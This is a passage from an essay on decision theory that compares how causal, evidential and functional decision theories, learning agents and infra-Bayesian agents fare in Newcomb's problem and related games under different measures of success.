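where both probabilities are those that would hold if everyone followed d. CDT and PDT agents take both boxes. EDT agents take one, provided that the forecast correlates strongly enough with the choice. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT beats EDT only if

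Δ < x / z

With the usual payoffs, x / z is 0.001, so CDT does better only if the switch raises the probability of a two-box forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. Suppose that one predictor reads brain activity and would remain 99% accurate whatever theory people followed. Another bases her predictions on people's schooling and has been right 99% of the time so far. Half the population has the schooling that she associates with two-boxing. A new decision theory would not change anyone's schooling, so she would still fill the box for the other half.

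| Predictor | Δ | Average if everyone follows EDT | Average if everyone follows CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads brain activity | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Goes by schooling | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Sjölander extends the comparison to other theories by assuming that if two theories recommend the same act, the predictor is equally likely to predict two-boxing under either. FDT then scores the same as EDT if FDT recommends one-boxing, and the same as CDT if FDT recommends two-boxing.

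A theory that has people choose at random can do better than all of these. Let q(p) be the probability of a two-box forecast for people who take both boxes with probability p. On average they earn x × p + z × (1 − q(p)). If the best p lies strictly between 0 and 1, q rises at the rate x / z there. (A point where q rises at that rate can also be the worst.) For example, if q(p) = p², people do best by taking both boxes 0.05% of the time, which earns them 25 cents more on average than always taking one. They would gain more if the predictor forecast two-boxing only when it was more likely than not, since they could then average $1,000,500 by taking both boxes exactly half the time.

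If the policy-maker taught people a new theory only after the predictor had filled the boxes, Δ would be zero and CDT would win.

### A causal agent who may be a simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines when an agent who follows CDT, but thinks she may be the predictor's simulation, can follow the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility. UDT also uses this standard.

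Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem gives herself an even chance of being the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends it. (This assumes that the simulated agent cares about how much the real one gets.)

A less accurate predictor makes it harder to say how likely the agent is to be a simulation. In one example, a predictor who is 75% accurate tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor simulates the agent. On heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails. On one view, "halfing", heads and tails remain equally likely, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. On another, "thirding", the three positions she could be in get the same probability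 because each is equally likely to arise, so she has a 1/3 chance. She takes one box on either view.

The two views can disagree when the predictor rarely runs a simulation. Suppose she runs one with probability r and otherwise fills the box at random.

| Standard | Probability of being the simulation | One-boxing is better if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante expected utility | Not needed | 0.1% |
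| CDT with thirding | r / (1 + r) | 0.1% |
| CDT with halfing | r / 2 | About 0.2% |

At r = 0.15%, an agent who follows CDT with halfing takes both boxes, although one-boxing has the higher ex ante expected utility. CDT with thirding gives the ex ante optimal threshold for one-boxing. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a more general result in 1997 for cases where everything that depends on the agent's choice is an exact copy of her. If she follows CDT with thirding and expects to follow any ex ante optimal policy, she sees nothing to gain by acting differently at the moment of choice.

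Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors and twins who only partly resemble the agent. A *dependence function* maps each policy the agent might have to the policy of the predictor or twin. The shape of this function determines what Cooper and colleagues can prove.

| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | An exact model with simulations exists, and every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT |
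| Differentiable (it has a definite slope everywhere) | Every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT, given suitable beliefs about who the agent might be |
| Continuous | Models with more and more simulations have CDT policies that approach the ex ante optimal ones |
| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable beliefs make the optimal policy compatible with CDT |

For the last result, beliefs count as reasonable only if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. The predictor who foresees two-boxing only when it is more likely than not shows why a jump in the function causes trouble. The best policy is to take both boxes half the time, and a CDT agent will follow it only if both options look equally good to her. If she thinks a simulation's choice settles whether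 the box is full, she must believe she has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the simulation. If the clear box held $2,000 instead of $1,000, she would have to believe the chance was 1 in 501. But the size of a prize should not affect how likely she thinks she is to be a simulation, and Cooper and colleagues rule out beliefs that vary with it.

Even when the function is smooth, compatibility is a weak guarantee. A policy is compatible with CDT when no small shift towards any act would raise its ex ante expected utility, and this can be true of bad policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that makes her forget and has to choose on two separate awakenings. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

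F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is how Theodora would behave if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Six simulations and one real Dorothea then make a choice, so thirding gives Dorothea a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. Her average utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². (Cooper and colleagues print this formula without the square, but the policies they report require it.)

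| Dorothea cooperates | Average utility | Compatible with CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% of the time | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% of the time | 2.19 | Yes |
| Always | 2.08 | No |

CDT permits both the best and the worst policy here. It gives an agent who expects to cooperate 36% of the time no reason to change that rate.

Cooper and colleagues also assume that the agent and those who depend on her randomise independently on each occasion, and they show that this assumption is necessary. A causal theorist is more likely to object to their measure, ex ante expected utility, because Cooper and colleagues calculate it by conditioning on the policy, as EDT does. They acknowledge that a causal evaluation can give a different answer, using the example of a predictor who bases the forecast on the agent's DNA. Once the agent has been born, committing to one box cannot cause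 a better forecast, so a causal evaluation of commitments favours two boxes, while their measure favours one.

Their beliefs must also go beyond uncertainty about literal simulations. Twins who wear differently coloured shoes know which twin they are, but CDT recommends cooperation only if each thinks she might somehow be the other. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that is sure to act as she does. Someone who does not already want CDT to agree with the ex ante optimum may find this suggestion hard to accept.

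### Learning which choice pays

The results so far assume that agents already know how their situation works, but an agent could instead face a problem many times and learn from its rewards. In 2016, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen tested standard learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. They reported that the algorithms ended up making the choice that maximises expected utility, which Nozick had contrasted with the dominant choice.

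In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings and come to favour the acts with the highest estimates. In their environments, rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as its act. They proved that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases a learner normally cannot converge even to that, so it never settles on a policy.

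One example is Slepnev's agent, which explores independently of its simulation in Newcomb's problem. The agent earns $1,000 more on average by taking both boxes, whatever it usually does, so one-boxing is not ratifiable, and a value-based learner cannot converge to one-boxing.

A learner can also converge to a mixed policy that is not optimal. An example is the version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing costs $200,000, if Death chooses a city by an independent draw from the agent's policy. The ratifiable policy, staying 60% of the time, is worth $400,000 on average. Staying 55% of the time would be worth $405,000, but an agent with that policy would find that staying pays more than fleeing and would begin to stay more often.

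### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, prove that a different kind of learner does take one box. Their theory is for agents with limited computing power, so it does not assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are simple programs that each recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent is rational by their criterion if it meets two conditions:

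- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing its advice, and the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. A hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it receives runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so the agent never permanently stops testing any of them.

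They then prove a lower bound on the agent's average reward. Suppose that in every round some option is certain to give a reward of at least L, and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L. The proof uses the hypothesis that always recommends this option and predicts a reward of at least L. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times.

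In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box always pays $1,000,000 and taking both always pays $1,000, so the agent must take one box in nearly every round. A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs are random, or look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time when the agent takes one box, and no efficient program could find a pattern in her mistakes. Then the agent averages at least $990,000.

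The measure counts only rewards that the agent actually receives, and one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples shows why. A safe option gives a reward of 0.5. A risky option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Researchers often score learners by *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent got and the reward another option would have given. A deterministic agent always regrets its choice here, because whichever option it rejects would have given more. By Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion, the agent succeeds if it learns to take the safe option. As in Skalse's problems, an outsider whose program doesn't affect the rewards could take the risky option and get 1, so the theorem's guarantee about what the agent can get doesn't rule out someone else getting more.

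The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it implies nothing about any particular round or about someone who faces Newcomb's problem once. It also doesn't determine the outcome of many games. When two of these agents play a prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, which many other learners never do. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can also come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, this includes patterns in which each averages barely more than $1,000.

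### The infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong, or who have no good reason to assign probabilities to them. Such an agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple working version and tested it on Newcomb's problem.

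They put $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the probability p with which the agent's policy takes one box. If her accuracy is α, she foresees one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Always taking one box is then worth $10 × α on average, and always taking both is worth $11 − $10 × α. These are equal when the accuracy, α, is 0.55. Aryal and colleagues ran the agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results. The agent took both boxes when α was below 0.55 and one box when α was above 0.55, and it earned the optimal amount.

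This experiment shows that the program works, but gives little reason to prefer the theory behind it. The agent already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how her forecast depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. When an agent is certain about its environment, preparing for the worst is the same as maximizing ordinary expected utility. Any agent that compared policies with the same formula would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent one-boxes for the right reason and that an EDT agent does not, but the winnings cannot show that.

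Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues does show the benefits and drawbacks of caution. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better lever also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. They compared their agent with a Bayesian agent that assigns a probability to the world being risky, and measured regret against the best policy for someone who knows which world it is.

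| Worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret, infra-Bayesian | Median regret, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

The cautious agent does far better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but clearly worse than a Bayesian who is right to think the world is probably safe. Which agent is better overall therefore depends on how we weigh worst-case performance against average performance.

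### Competition between theories

Topper (2020) argues in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that we should prefer whichever theory best maximises utility. Topper reports that FDT performs well on several classic game theory problems, and also has it compete directly with other theories in an evolutionary simulation.

Success in such a contest can differ sharply from success by Sjölander's measure. For example, a share f of a population might follow FDT while everyone else follows CDT. People meet at random and play the twins' prisoner's dilemma without knowing which theory the other player follows. An FDT agent reasons that the other FDT agents will choose as she does, so she cooperates if f is above 0.1%.

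| | FDT agent averages | CDT agent averages |
|---|---|---|
| Players cannot tell who follows FDT, and f is above 0.1% | $1,000,000 × f | $1,000,000 × f + $1,000 |
| Players can tell | $999,000 × f + $1,000 | $1,000 |

When players cannot tell and f is above 0.1%, CDT agents earn $1,000 more than FDT agents. If wealth leads to more offspring, FDT's share then shrinks to about 0.1%. Below that share, FDT agents defect too, and everyone earns $1,000. When they can tell, FDT agents cooperate only with each other, and FDT spreads. A policy-maker who had to choose one theory for everybody would prefer FDT in both cases, since a population of FDT agents earns $1,000,000 each and a population of CDT agents earns $1,000. (Sjölander's framework does not yet cover people who affect one another, an extension he leaves for future work.)

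In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) suggest another test, which estimates how well an agent reflects on itself from its average performance across a large set of environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. This average doesn't rely on any single game, but someone still has to decide which environments to include and how much each one counts.

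### How the forecast depends on the agent

The measures can give different results even for one agent playing Newcomb's problem for the usual sums. Suppose the predictor might make her forecast in any of three ways. In each case, her forecasts correlate strongly with what people choose, and the agent does not know what their own genes imply.

| Basis of the forecast | Best choice to teach everyone | Best policy ex ante | What a value-based learner comes to prefer |
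|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's genes | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| A separate run of the agent's program, with its own random choices | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| The act the agent will actually perform, even when it is experimenting | One box | One box | One box |

Teaching people a new theory does not change their genes, so Sjölander's measure favours taking two boxes in the first row. Cooper and colleagues' measure favours taking one box because it counts the agent's policy as evidence about the genes. Each result follows from a prior choice about what to hold fixed. Sjölander holds fixed everything that a change of theory would not causally affect, whereas Cooper and colleagues hold fixed only what the agent's policy gives no evidence about.

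The second row shows why learners can reach opposite conclusions about the same predictor. A learner that experiments at random does so independently of the simulation, so it comes to prefer both boxes. But Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can schedule its tests by a fixed calculation instead. A predictor who runs the whole program with the same history of rewards will then foresee each test, and will fill the opaque box whenever the agent tests taking only that box. For this agent, the second kind of forecast amounts to the third, and it learns to take one box. If the predictor went only by the agent's usual behaviour, an agent that usually took both boxes would find the opaque box empty whenever it tested taking one, and would have no reason to change.
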